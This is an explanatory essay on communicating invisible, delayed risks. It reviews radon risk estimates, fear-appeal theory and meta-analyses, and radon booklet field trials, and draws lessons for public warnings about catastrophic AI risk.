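# What health campaigns about invisible, delayed risks teach about communicating AI risk

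## Why invisible and delayed risks are hard to communicate

Risk communication means telling people about a danger, usually in the hope that they will act on it. Governments and charities have done this for decades with dangers that people can't see at work, such as germs on hands, radon gas in basements, the damage tobacco smoke does to lungs, and carbon dioxide in the air. Many of these campaigns disappointed their funders, and researchers began to test which messages make people take such a danger seriously and which make them dismiss it or take offence. People who fear that advanced AI could kill on a very large scale now face a similar problem, but they have a much shorter record of tests to draw on.

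### A house at the action level

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock and soil and collects indoors. Its decay products lodge in the lungs, where their radiation can cause cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells owners to fix a house once the gas reaches 4 picocuries per litre of air, about three times the average indoor level. EPA's *Health Risk of Radon* estimates that lifetime exposure at that level would kill about 62 of every 1,000 smokers through lung cancer, and about 7 of every 1,000 people who have never smoked.

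The figure for never-smokers comes from the agency's risk assessment, EPA (2003), which multiplies lifetime exposure by the risk per unit of exposure. The unit is the working level month, which measures the radiation that radon's decay products can release in a given volume of air. A person who spends 70% of their time at home in such a house takes in 0.576 units a year, or about 44 over a never-smoker's expected 76 years. Each unit carries a 1.67 in 10,000 chance of a fatal lung cancer, which gives a lifetime risk of 0.73%. The chance per unit is roughly nine times as high for a lifelong smoker, because smoke and radon multiply each other's effect.

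The chance of cancer per unit of exposure is the uncertain part. The EPA derived it from lung-cancer deaths in 11 groups of underground miners. Exposure in homes is generally lower than the lowest levels that clearly raised the miners' risk, so the EPA had to extrapolate to lower exposures. The agency thinks its estimates for smokers and for the whole population may be off by a factor of two or three. Estimates based on studies of homes are lower. Darby and colleagues pooled European studies of residents with and without lung cancer, and a review, *The health effects of radon and uranium on the population of Kazakhstan*, gives their results. By age 75, 10% of smokers get lung cancer in a house with no radon, 12% at 100 becquerels per cubic metre and 16% at 400. For never-smokers the shares are 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.7%. The EPA's action level is about 150 becquerels per cubic metre, which implies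 about 25 extra cancers among 1,000 smokers and one among 1,000 never-smokers, not counting cancers after age 75.

Even at the higher American figures, a community would have trouble noticing its radon deaths. In a settled community of 1,000 never-smokers of all ages, seven deaths over a lifetime come to about one every ten years. Among 1,000 smokers there would be a little less than one a year. The people who die are 65 on average, an age at which lung cancer deaths are not unusual, and if they smoked, their neighbours will reasonably blame smoking. *The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers* puts the chance of lung cancer by age 75 at 14 to 16% for men who smoke in Germany, Britain and Italy, or about 150 in every 1,000. The 62 deaths attributed to radon are hard to distinguish from these cases, and some are the same cases, since the EPA also counts people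 who would have died of lung cancer later without radon. Even a never-smoker's death from lung cancer can't be confidently blamed on radon, which at average exposure accounts for only about one in four such deaths. The national toll of 21,000 deaths a year, with a range from 8,000 to 45,000, is a model's estimate because death certificates can't show which lung cancers radon caused.

### Four features

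People cannot see or smell radon, and almost nobody can recall a case of harm from it. Hevey (2017), in *Radon Risk and Remediation*, a review of the psychology, points out that sights and smells normally prompt people to protect themselves, and that people judge how likely a harm is by how easily they can recall a case of it.

The harm also comes late. *Lung cancer mortality attributable to residential radon in Germany* counts exposure from 5 to 34 years before the diagnosis. The CDC, the US public health agency, says in *Radon and Your Health* that most people have no symptoms until the cancer is advanced. A householder who puts off the test for another year therefore feels no worse for it. Hevey adds that many people believe they can undo the damage later.

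The harm is also only probable, and 993 of the 1,000 never-smokers will escape it. It is unclear how much this explains people's lack of concern. The technical report *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites evidence that people hardly worry about a yearly risk of one in a million, and that most find a yearly risk of death of one in a thousand unacceptable. Spread over a lifetime, the EPA's figure for smokers is about one in 1,200 a year, close enough to the unacceptable level that smokers in such houses ought to be alarmed. But people apply the risk to others. Hevey describes residents of a very high-radon district in Ireland who thought the gas threatened their community but not themselves.

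Last, nobody can trace a victim to the cause. *Radon Risk Communication through News Stories* (Negreira-Rey, Vázquez-Herrero and Forja-Pena, 2024) lists this among the reasons why the risks of radon are hard to communicate. Without traceable deaths, people never get the feedback that would correct a wrong guess about the danger. This is a safer claim than the old finding that people feel more for a named victim than for a statistic, which has weakened. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, records one attempt to replicate a well-known experiment on donations, in which Maier and colleagues (2024) found no such effect.

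These four features make indifference easy. *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* (Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz, 1987) reports that apathy was the most common response in surveys in New Jersey. Sandman later recalled that the authorities had expected panic. But the four features cannot be the whole explanation. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy* describes a public that ignored official warnings about natural radon, while angry citizens stopped a plan for soil containing low-level radioactive waste, although state experts thought the threat insignificant. Radiation from that soil would have been just as invisible and any cancer just as late, but the waste was man-made and somebody had decided where to put it.

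Other hazards share these four features to different degrees. Germs are invisible, but they make people ill within days, and others can see who is sick even when nobody knows the source of the infection. Smokers can see and smell the smoke but not the damage it does, which takes decades to appear. Their deaths are much easier to trace to smoking than radon deaths are to radon. In the three European countries above, never-smokers' risk by age 75 was at most 0.6%, so cigarettes account for more than nine in ten lung cancers among men who smoke. In the United States, radon accounts for about one in eight lung-cancer deaths among people who have ever smoked. Climate change comes closest to having all four features. Carbon dioxide is invisible, its effects build up over decades, and although a flood is visible, scientists can usually say only how much more likely climate change made it. Delay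 may also affect how people perceive different risks in different ways. In the survey behind *Credible Threat*, people who thought the consequences of climate change were more distant also thought scientists understood it less well, but the reverse was true for pandemic coronavirus.

### Catastrophic AI risk, and some terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI, through misuse or loss of human control, causes mass death or human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, warn of it. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced AI systems, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses the idea. People who know the technology well disagree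 about the probability, and they can't estimate it from past deaths because no such catastrophe has happened.

Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, such as a radon leaflet that opens with a diseased lung. How large the threat looks depends on its severity (how bad the reader thinks the harm would be) and her susceptibility (how likely she thinks it is to reach her). Efficacy concerns the remedy. She may doubt that a pipe and a fan under the floor would remove the gas (a lack of response efficacy) or that she could get them installed (a lack of self-efficacy). Where no household can remove the danger alone, what matters more is collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can bring about the change. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high a person ranks it among her concerns, so someone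 may be quite sure that radon kills and still go years without thinking about it.

Warnings can also provoke reactance, the anger and counter-argument that arise when people feel a message threatens their freedom. Another response is defensive avoidance, in which people lower their fear by ignoring, denying or playing down the threat instead of acting on it. Hevey describes readers at high risk who criticize the evidence that radon causes cancer but accept without scrutiny that it has no smell. A boomerang effect is a measured change in the opposite direction to the one intended. Backlash is the general word for reactance, boomerang effects, rejection along party lines and loss of trust in the messenger.

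### The ladder of outcomes

A campaign can succeed at several levels. At the lowest, people like a message or rate it as convincing. They may also believe what it tells them, then intend to act, then act. At the highest level, a legislature changes the law.

Health campaigns can lose people at every step between hearing about a risk and acting on it. Hevey divides the path from a radon campaign to a safe house into 17 steps, from being exposed to the information, through noticing, understanding and believing it, to testing, repairing and testing again. If, hypothetically, nine in ten people completed each step, only about one in six would complete them all. Actual follow-through is also low. Campaigns do raise awareness of radon, but in the international comparison Hevey cites, only about one household in five repairs the house after a dangerous reading.

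Not everyone has to climb the ladder to be protected. Negreira-Rey and colleagues explain that since 2019, Spain's building code has required new and remodelled buildings in the riskiest municipalities to stay below a fixed radon limit, which protects even tenants who have never heard of the gas. Campaigners therefore need to know which rung they are aiming at. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this point to AI, warning that a goal such as "inform people about AI risk" is too vague to identify an audience or an action.

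Researchers studying risk communication have mostly measured people's knowledge rather than their behavior. For *Communication about environmental health risks* (2010), Fitzpatrick-Lewis, Yost and colleagues screened 14,155 records and found 24 usable studies, on subjects from radon to floods. They rated all 24 weak, in many cases because the original papers didn't explain how the work was done. Most were one-time surveys or interviews, and the most common outcome was knowledge. In one of the better designs, 96 women of childbearing age in New Jersey learned about contaminated fish from either a brochure or a class. Of those who took the class, 96% understood the information, compared with 72% of those who read the brochure. This difference in understanding doesn't show how much fish the women went on to eat.

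### How far to trust each kind of study

Suppose a survey finds that people who remember a radon advertisement test their homes more often. The advertisement may have prompted them to test, or they may have noticed it because they were already worried. Random assignment rules out the second explanation because chance decides who sees the message, and a comparison group that does not see it shows what would have happened anyway. But if a randomized study measures only questionnaire answers, it cannot show whether people repaired their homes.

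| Design | What researchers do | Highest rung it usually reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time survey | Ask people what they think, saw and did | Belief, or action as people report it | Cannot separate cause from coincidence |
| Laboratory or online experiment | Assign messages at random and ask questions soon afterwards | Intention | Readers pay unusual attention, and the effect may fade |
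| Megastudy | Compare many interventions on the same outcomes in one large experiment | Intention, sometimes a small action | Shares the limits of the single experiment, but ranks messages fairly |
| Field trial | Assign messages at random in ordinary life and measure what people do | Action | Costly, and tied to one place and time |
| Population study | Compare places or years with more and less campaigning | Action, and sometimes deaths | Taxes, laws or prices may have changed too |
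| Meta-analysis | Pool the results of many studies | Whatever the studies measured | Inherits their faults |

Researchers often compare results across different scales using the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages expressed in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individuals differ. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 58% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. But d does not indicate what kind of outcome was measured. A d of 0.2 for how worried people feel and a d of 0.2 for the number of houses repaired look identical in a table, although only the repairs reduce radon in the air.

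## How frightening messages work: theory and pooled experiments

Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the early 1950s and still disagree about when frightening people helps. The worry that fear might backfire goes back to a 1953 study by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they described several bad reactions to a topic that makes people anxious. Some people stop paying attention, some turn on the messenger and reject the arguments, and others fall into defensive avoidance, forgetting what they heard or losing interest.

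This left campaigners wondering how much fear to use. Later theorists thought the answer depended on the reader, because the same frightening leaflet might lead one person to order a radon test and another to throw the leaflet away.

### The extended parallel process model

Kim Witte published her extended parallel process model in 1992, and many researchers have since set out to test it. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) describes the earlier work it draws on. Witte took the idea that fear is unpleasant, and that people want to be rid of it, from the earliest research. Howard Leventhal had distinguished dealing with the danger from dealing with the feeling, and these became the two parallel processes in the model's name. Other theories supplied a list of what people weigh up before they respond in one of these two ways.

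Suppose a householder opens a leaflet about radon and first appraises the threat. If she thinks doctors can usually cure lung cancer, she will judge the severity to be low. If she thinks radon is a problem for other people's houses, she will judge her own susceptibility to be low. In either case she has no reason to read on and does nothing. The Irish residents who believed that radon threatened their community but not themselves would have stopped at this stage.

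If a threat looks large to someone, she becomes frightened, and the fear makes her judge whether the remedy works and whether she can carry it out. Her next step depends on whether the threat or her ability to remove it seems greater to her.

If perceived efficacy outweighs perceived threat, she tries to control the danger. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives seeking information and forming an intention as typical examples, so she might read about test kits and decide to buy one. If the threat outweighs efficacy, she tries to control her fear instead. Moussaoui and colleagues list avoiding the information, denying it, suppressing thoughts about it, and reappraisal, which means finding a reason to think the danger is smaller. Their questionnaire's examples of reappraisal included knowing people with unhealthy habits who had lived long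 lives and trusting that doctors would find a cure. Thoughts like these would ease the householder's fear without reducing the radon in her home.

On this theory, making a threat look bigger pushes a confident reader towards action but may push a helpless one from mild concern into denial. Because the effect of threat depends on efficacy (a statistical interaction), an experimenter has to vary both to test the theory properly.

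Many leaflets describe a danger without mentioning a remedy. Witte and her colleague Mike Allen thought that readers would then judge what they could do from past experience and existing beliefs. A poster about germs can therefore leave out soap, because readers already know to wash their hands. Few people know how to get radon out of a basement, and probably fewer know what a private citizen could do about catastrophic AI risk. If Witte and Allen were right, a warning without a remedy should work less well for radon and AI than for germs.

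The model is hard to refute because it has no common scale for threat and efficacy, so nobody can predict at what point a given reader will switch from action to denial. Moussaoui and colleagues report that Paul Mongeau, who has reviewed this research since the 1980s, concluded that no existing explanation of fear appeals fits all the evidence.

### Reactance

Jack Brehm's theory of reactance assumes that people want to choose for themselves. When a message seems to take a choice away, they may ignore the advice, or do the forbidden thing to prove they still can. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes how experimenters provoke this reaction through wording. The forceful version of a message uses words such as "must" and "have to", while the gentle version uses "could" and "consider".

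Researchers pooled these experiments twice in 2025. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) covers 33 studies, in which controlling language increased anger (r = .21) and counter-argument (r = .17). Here r is a correlation, from −1 to 1, and an r of .21 corresponds to a d of about 0.43. Angrier readers were also less persuaded (r = −.23). Multiplying the two correlations gives a rough estimate of how much a commanding tone changes persuasion through anger alone, about −0.05, or a d of −0.1. Even this may overstate the effect, since people who disagreed with the advice from the start are also more likely to get angry at it. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found much the same pattern. Petrova reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but fairly weak, and that messages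 with more forceful features did not provoke a stronger reaction.

Reactance theory and Witte's model predict different failures. If a radon leaflet describes death from lung cancer at length but offers no remedy and makes no request, Witte would expect denial. Brehm would expect no particular trouble, because nobody has told the reader what to do. A second leaflet might calmly describe radon as a moderate risk, explain that a cheap kit will measure it, and end with the words "You must test your home this week." On Witte's model the worst likely outcome is indifference, but reactance theory predicts annoyance. The second leaflet needs a softer verb than "must". The first needs a remedy, but a campaigner who words it as an order could prevent denial and still annoy readers.

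There is some evidence that people resent orders more than bad news. In six comparisons in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, messages about the losses from ignoring advice provoked almost the same anger and counter-argument as messages about the gains from following it. But six comparisons are not many, and a message about losses is not necessarily frightening.

The theories are harder to separate in practice than in principle. Witte and Allen counted reactance as one of the ways people control their fear, so a reader's anger is consistent with both. Angry readers may still take the advice. Moussaoui and colleagues cite a four-country study of cigarette labels in which smokers who showed stronger reactance were slightly more likely to try to quit.

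It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. Ma and colleagues covered personal matters such as smoking and drinking, and left out behaviour that benefits others, such as organ donation. Asking the public to support a law on AI may provoke less reactance than telling them to give up a habit. But people who use AI every day could see the same request as a threat to something they enjoy.

### What the pooled experiments found

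Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. As Witte's model predicts, behaviour changed most when a strong fear appeal came with a high-efficacy message, and defensive reactions were greatest when it came with a low-efficacy one. However, Bigsby and Albarracín's *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022) points out that Witte and Allen tested the combination with an ordinary analysis of variance instead of the version designed for meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise studies.

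*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest analysis, pooled 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study compared a group shown a message meant to frighten them with a group shown something milder or nothing. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction, with an average effect of d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

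To see how big this is, pick one person at random from each group. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two people has an average of 0.29 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The person who saw the frightening message scores higher whenever this difference is above zero. The chance of that is the share of a bell curve that lies below 0.29/1.41 = 0.205, which is 58%. With a useless message it would be 50%. (The average person who saw the message would outscore about 61% of the comparison group. The figure for two random people is lower because both of them vary.)

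The people in these studies were not typical of the public. Their average age was 23, and 145 of the 248 samples consisted of university students. In about four out of five samples, the researchers measured the outcome on the same day that people received the message, so most of the evidence concerns what people think or intend soon afterwards.

Dolores Albarracín, the senior author, said of frightening messages in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". That is true of the categories the team compared, but it does not mean that every message was harmless. About 85% of the variation among the results came from real differences between studies rather than chance. Combined with the width of the confidence interval, this implies that the true effects had a standard deviation of a little under 0.5.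 If they follow a bell curve centered on 0.29, roughly a quarter of them are below zero. In one experiment, 45 people with a strong commitment to drunk driving saw either a message that mentioned death or a comparison message, and those who saw the message about death had attitudes more than a standard deviation worse. The category that came closest to backfiring overall contained 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. Its average effect was −0.11, but the interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so there may have been no effect.

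Messages that raised both severity and susceptibility had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for messages that raised severity alone. To vary susceptibility, an experiment on breast cancer told women in one version that one in fourteen of them would develop the disease, and in another added "You also run that risk!" Raising severity alone had no reliable effect on what people did (the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.42), whereas raising both did (0.24 to 0.63). The severity of human extinction is already obvious, so this evidence suggests that campaigners warning about it may do better to explain how the danger could reach the reader than to describe it in more frightening detail.

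Messages that asked for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, had about twice the effect of those that asked for a lasting habit (0.43 against 0.21). Testing a home for radon and writing to a legislator are both single acts. But this comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways too.

Tannenbaum and colleagues could compare very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in only 21 samples. The difference in persuasion was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, which supports neither the old idea that strong fear persuades less than moderate fear nor the opposite idea that more fear is always better. *How Scary Are Threat Appeals* finds that experimental messages arouse about as much fear as people report after events such as wars and hurricanes (2.15 and 2.01 on a standardized scale). This addresses the objection that no ethics committee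 would allow a really terrifying message in a laboratory. There is still some doubt about the shape of the relationship between fear and persuasion. Bigsby and Albarracín mention newer studies that followed the same people through different levels of fear and found that persuasion did not rise in a straight line.

### With and without a remedy

Witte's model has a strong version, in which a frightening message without an efficacy statement backfires, and a weak version, in which the message still works but less well than it would with one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 in the 92 samples whose message included an efficacy statement and 0.21 in the 154 whose message did not. Both averages are reliably above zero, which favours the weak version.

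Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2012), in *Threatening communication*, thought that most of the studies in such analyses could not settle the matter. They accepted only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, with groups for all four combinations of high and low. Six studies qualified. Among people with high efficacy, those who got the high threat acted more than those who got the low threat (d = 0.31). Among people who got the high threat, those with high efficacy acted more than those with low efficacy (d = 0.71). Neither threat nor efficacy had a reliable effect when the other was low.

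The group with high threat and high efficacy is set at zero in the table, which shows how far the other groups' behaviour fell below that level.

| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low threat** | No reliable difference from the group below or the group to the right | −0.31 |
| **High threat** | −0.71 | 0 |

The two findings of no effect do not quite fit the figures in this table. If threat had no effect when efficacy was low, the two groups on the left would be equal. If efficacy had no effect when threat was low, the two groups in the top row would be equal. The bottom-left and top-right groups would then also be equal, but they are 0.40 apart. So at least one of the two effects probably exists, and six studies were too few to detect it. If the top-left group was halfway between its neighbours, at −0.51, then frightening people without giving them a remedy reduced action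 by 0.20, and giving them a remedy without frightening them increased it by 0.20. This is only a rough guide, because pooled figures do not always add up exactly, but it shows that there could still be a modest boomerang effect when so few studies find "no effect".

Some of the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled also found that frightening messages worked better when paired with stronger efficacy messages. In one of the larger ones, by Wong and Cappella, the frightening message had no effect on people's intentions in the low-efficacy condition (−0.01) and a large effect in the high-efficacy condition (0.81), with more than 270 people in each comparison. Smalec and Klingle urged people with bulimia to seek help. The effect was 1.40 when the message assured them that this would be easy, and −0.60 when it warned that it would probably be "pretty difficult to admit to some stranger".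 Only 22 people took part in each comparison, though, so the negative result could easily be chance. There are exceptions. When Wurtele and Maddux tried to persuade women to exercise, the frightening message worked best with no efficacy statement (1.42) and failed when the only addition was an assurance that the women were capable of exercising (−0.11).

That odd result fits a later finding by Bigsby and Albarracín, who pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. They separated response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) from self-efficacy (whether people can carry it out). Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they explained that the action works and 0.18 when they did not address this. Assuring people that they could carry out the action made no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). In Witte's model, people need both kinds of efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín advise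 campaigners always to include response efficacy and see no proof that self-efficacy adds anything.

Campaigners should be careful with the second half of that advice. Two-thirds of the comparisons involved messages that did not mention self-efficacy, and Wurtele and Maddux ran the only qualifying experiment that varied it independently. Bigsby and Albarracín also examined 19 comparisons in which researchers had varied the efficacy information within frightening messages. Adding information about response efficacy alone raised intentions and behaviour by 0.73, and adding both kinds raised them by 0.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These effects are close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found, and much larger than the effect of fear itself. The best way to improve an existing frightening message may be to add a remedy that readers believe will work.

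Tests of real campaign material do not always support this. Moussaoui and colleagues tested an online Red Cross course on preventing heart disease, cancer and similar illnesses with 230 people in Mexico and Chile who each had at least one unhealthy habit. Some saw only the videos about the dangers. Others also learned how much healthier they would be if they changed, and got practical help, such as how to judge a serving of vegetables or do a squat. The people who got this added material did not differ reliably from the rest in their intentions or sense of efficacy. The groups had between 67 and 84 members, so the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 0.43 and 0.21. Or the added material may simply have failed to make anyone feel more capable. People who did feel more capable had stronger intentions to change, as Witte would expect,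 but contrary to her theory they also showed more denial.

### Why the analyses disagree

The three later analyses asked somewhat different questions and admitted different studies.

| Analysis | What qualified | Outcomes | Compared with | Effect of the frightening message (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently | Behaviour | A lower threat at the same level of efficacy | 0.31 with high efficacy, no reliable effect with low |
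| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples in which researchers varied how much fear the message depicted | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaged | No message where possible, otherwise a neutral or milder one | 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons with enough detail to classify the efficacy information | Intentions and behaviour | No message, a message without fear, or a milder one | 0.35 with response efficacy, 0.18 without |

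Part of the disagreement comes from which outcomes were counted. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged whatever outcomes a study had measured, so a change in attitude counted as much as a change in behaviour. They justified this by showing that attitudes, intentions and behaviour moved closely together in studies that measured all three, but those studies supplied only 17 of the 248 samples. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, which is harder to change. Across eight comparisons they found an overall effect of 0.11, which was not statistically significant (p = .22). The p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.29, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly harmful to as large as Tannenbaum and colleagues' average. Some readers take the result as evidence that fear appeals don't change behaviour, but it is too imprecise to show that.

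When a study offered a choice of comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred one that had seen no message. But people who read a frightening leaflet about radon also learn that radon exists and collects indoors, so some of the 0.29 effect may come from information rather than fear. The studies seldom separate the two, because researchers measured fear in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those, the frightening messages raised fear by a full standard deviation. Peters and colleagues came closer to isolating the threat by comparing high threat with low threat while efficacy stayed the same. Tannenbaum and colleagues' comparison suits a campaigner choosing between a frightening leaflet and no leaflet, but it probably overstates the benefit of fear for one choosing between a frightening leaflet and a sober one.

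"Low efficacy" also means different things in different studies. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, it mostly means that the message did not mention a remedy, and many readers will have known one already. Experiments that deliberately vary efficacy often go further and cast doubt on the remedy. One message about HIV, for example, warned that infection was possible even with a condom. Bigsby and Albarracín分析 separated messages that did not mention efficacy from messages that discouraged the recommended action. Messages that called the action difficult had an average effect of 0.09, with an interval that included zero, and messages that called it ineffective still had an effect of 0.23. Neither kind of discouraging message backfired on average, but these estimates rest on only 10 and 17 comparisons respectively. For ethical reasons, few researchers want to tell people that they cannot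 protect themselves.

### The dispute of 2018

In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and three colleagues took the sceptical case further, arguing that a threatening message has no effect, or may backfire, unless its readers have high efficacy. According to Malouff's *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, their argument rests mainly on two claims. The first is that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working without high self-efficacy. The second is that smokers have little confidence that they can quit, so frightening cigarette packets reach the people least able to act on the warning.

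The journal published seven replies. Malouff agreed that experiments have value but disputed what should count as evidence. Brewer, Hall and Noar replied that pictorial cigarette warnings increase quitting. White and Albarracín defended the laboratory evidence that fear appeals change behaviour; Albarracín had co-authored both of the large analyses. Borland observed that most theories, including those that support the use of threats, predict more action from people who believe they can act.

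Despite their papers' sharp titles, the two sides would give a campaigner nearly the same advice. Brewer and colleagues thought that warnings would probably work even better with a message about self-efficacy, and Moussaoui and colleagues describe a general consensus that it helps to tell people how to cope with a threat. Kok and colleagues also doubt that a sense of risk is the main factor in whether people start or stop smoking. If they are right, even a well-designed fear appeal may be a poor use of a campaign's money.

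The dispute matters most to campaigners who have no good remedy to offer. They should keep quiet until they find one if the strong version of Witte's model is right, whereas the weak version implies that a warning without a remedy still does some good. The averages favour the weak version, but much of the evidence for it comes from measures of attitudes and intentions, and from health problems for which people already knew a remedy. Campaigners who warn about an unfamiliar danger therefore have less reason to rely on the weak version.

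More recent research has added little evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal, and uptake was the same.

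There is also very little evidence about dangers that individuals can't remove by themselves. Bigsby and Albarracín found effects of 0.55 for messages about cancer and 0.52 for those about vaccines, other diseases and weight, but only 0.06 for environmental messages, across 11 comparisons. Witte's model may explain the gap, since readers know that one household's recycling will not save a forest. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect of 0.24 for environmental and social topics, perhaps because they included attitudes, which are easier to change. Catastrophic AI risk is more like environmental damage than tetanus, because no injection will protect one person from it. Campaigners can instead try to build collective efficacy, but neither team classified messages by whether they were meant to do this.

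## Field trials on radon testing and handwashing

Most experiments on fear appeals end with a questionnaire, but radon researchers can count orders for test kits, which a household has to order if it takes the warning seriously. These orders are closer to a measure of protection, and awareness is a poor substitute for them. *Radon awareness, testing, and remediation survey among New York State residents* (2000) found that 82% of 1,209 people had heard of radon, but only 15% of those who had heard of it had tested their homes.

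### Numbers, words and commands in New York

In 1986 New York State's energy research agency recruited about 2,300 households at random from seven geological areas and gave each three radon monitors. It promised the owners their readings but had not settled how to explain them. State officials wanted to get people with high readings to repair their houses without frightening everyone else. The EPA paid for several different explanations, which turned the survey into an experiment. Smith, Desvousges and colleagues (1990), in *Can public information programs affect risk perceptions?*, describe it as the first controlled evaluation of materials about radon.

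Four of the explanations were booklets. Two gave numbers, such as the likely range of lung cancers among 1,000 people at each radon level, and two described the risk in words. In each pair, one booklet told owners what to do at a given reading (the researchers called this "command"), and the other helped them judge for themselves, much as a consumer magazine would ("cajole"). Other households got the EPA's brochure or a one-page fact sheet. Interviewers telephoned the owners before and after.

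Johnson and Fisher (1989) found in *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment* that no booklet did best on every measure, so the choice between them would depend on the booklet's purpose. People learned the most from the cajoling booklet without numbers, judging by a quiz. The two booklets with numbers did best at matching people's sense of their own risk to their radon readings. The booklets that used commands and the EPA brochure left homeowners less willing to pay for further information, which may mean that they felt they knew enough.

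The short fact sheet did badly on every criterion in the project's interim report, *Communicating radon risk effectively*. Smith and colleagues warn that giving people minimal information to avoid alarming them can alarm them instead. In Johnson and Fisher's statistical model, either numerical booklet lowered perceived danger by about 0.086 on the model's scale compared with the fact sheet, for owners with the same reading and the same earlier opinion. Each extra picocurie per litre raised it by 0.016. Replacing the fact sheet with a numerical booklet therefore lowered perceived danger about as much as a reading 5 picocuries per litre lower would have, a difference larger than the EPA's action level.

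Numbers also help people interpret readings near the limit. Smith and colleagues found that people who get categories without numbers can treat the boundaries as thresholds. A reading of 4.1 picocuries carries only about 5% more risk than a reading of 3.9, but an owner who knows only that the limit is 4 may call a contractor at 4.1 and do nothing at 3.9.

The owners were quite willing to change their minds. Johnson and Fisher modeled each person's later opinion as a weighted average of the earlier opinion, which got a weight of only about 0.3, and the new information. Most readings were low, and the average rating of radon's seriousness fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on a ten-point scale. Even so, people seem to have taken the information as far more alarming than its writers intended. The model implies that they inferred a risk about ten times the technical estimate, although that figure depends on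 many assumptions.

The researchers had discouraged owners from acting before the year-long readings came in, so at this stage they could compare the booklets' effects on knowledge and belief, but not on house repairs.

### What people wrongly believe about radon

Ann Bostrom, Baruch Fischhoff and Granger Morgan thought that writers of such booklets should start from what readers already believe. Their mental-models approach begins with a diagram of how experts think the harm occurs. For radon, the diagram runs from uranium in the soil through cracks in the foundations to the lungs, and includes the points where somebody could intervene. The researchers then ask ordinary people open questions about the hazard and compare their answers with the diagram. A useful booklet fills the gaps in readers' knowledge that matter for a decision and corrects the errors that would lead to a bad one.

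*Characterizing Mental Models of Hazardous Processes* (1992) reported an error that could defeat a whole campaign. Some people thought that radon contaminates a house permanently, as long-lived nuclear waste would. Even a leaflet that described lung cancer in great detail would give them little reason to test, because they would expect a bad result to leave them with a house they could neither clean nor sell. In fact, half of any quantity of radon decays in less than four days, and the decay products that do most of the damage disappear within hours, so the air improves soon after the gas stops coming in.

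Bostrom (1997), in *Risk Perceptions*, mentions others who think exposure comes mainly from industrial or mining waste. A family with that belief and no mine nearby would feel safe. She also warns that an incomplete correction can cause undue worry if people learn how serious the harm is but not how to control it. Witte predicts this too, but the mental-models approach gives the writer more guidance. "Radon can be removed" is a statement about response efficacy, and a reader who believes contamination is permanent will not accept it without an explanation of why it is true.

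*Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) used the approach to compare three radon brochures. Readers thought aloud, solved problems, and took a true-or-false test that let them say how sure they were. The study included the problems because someone can remember that radon is a gas and still fail to work out what to do about it. None of these methods measures whether people go on to test for radon.

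Decades later, some people still held wrong beliefs about radon. For *Residents' perceptions of radon health risks*, Khan and Chreim (2019) interviewed 35 people in and around Ottawa, where radon levels are relatively high. Some said that new houses have no radon, that houses on clay can't have it, or that it is a problem for Winnipeg and the west. People who had tested or repaired their homes often mentioned a personal connection to the risk. One had a daughter who had slept in the basement for thirteen years. The researchers chose most of the participants because they already knew something about radon, so the interviews cannot show how common any belief is, but they do show that people can know something about radon and still have a reason to ignore it.

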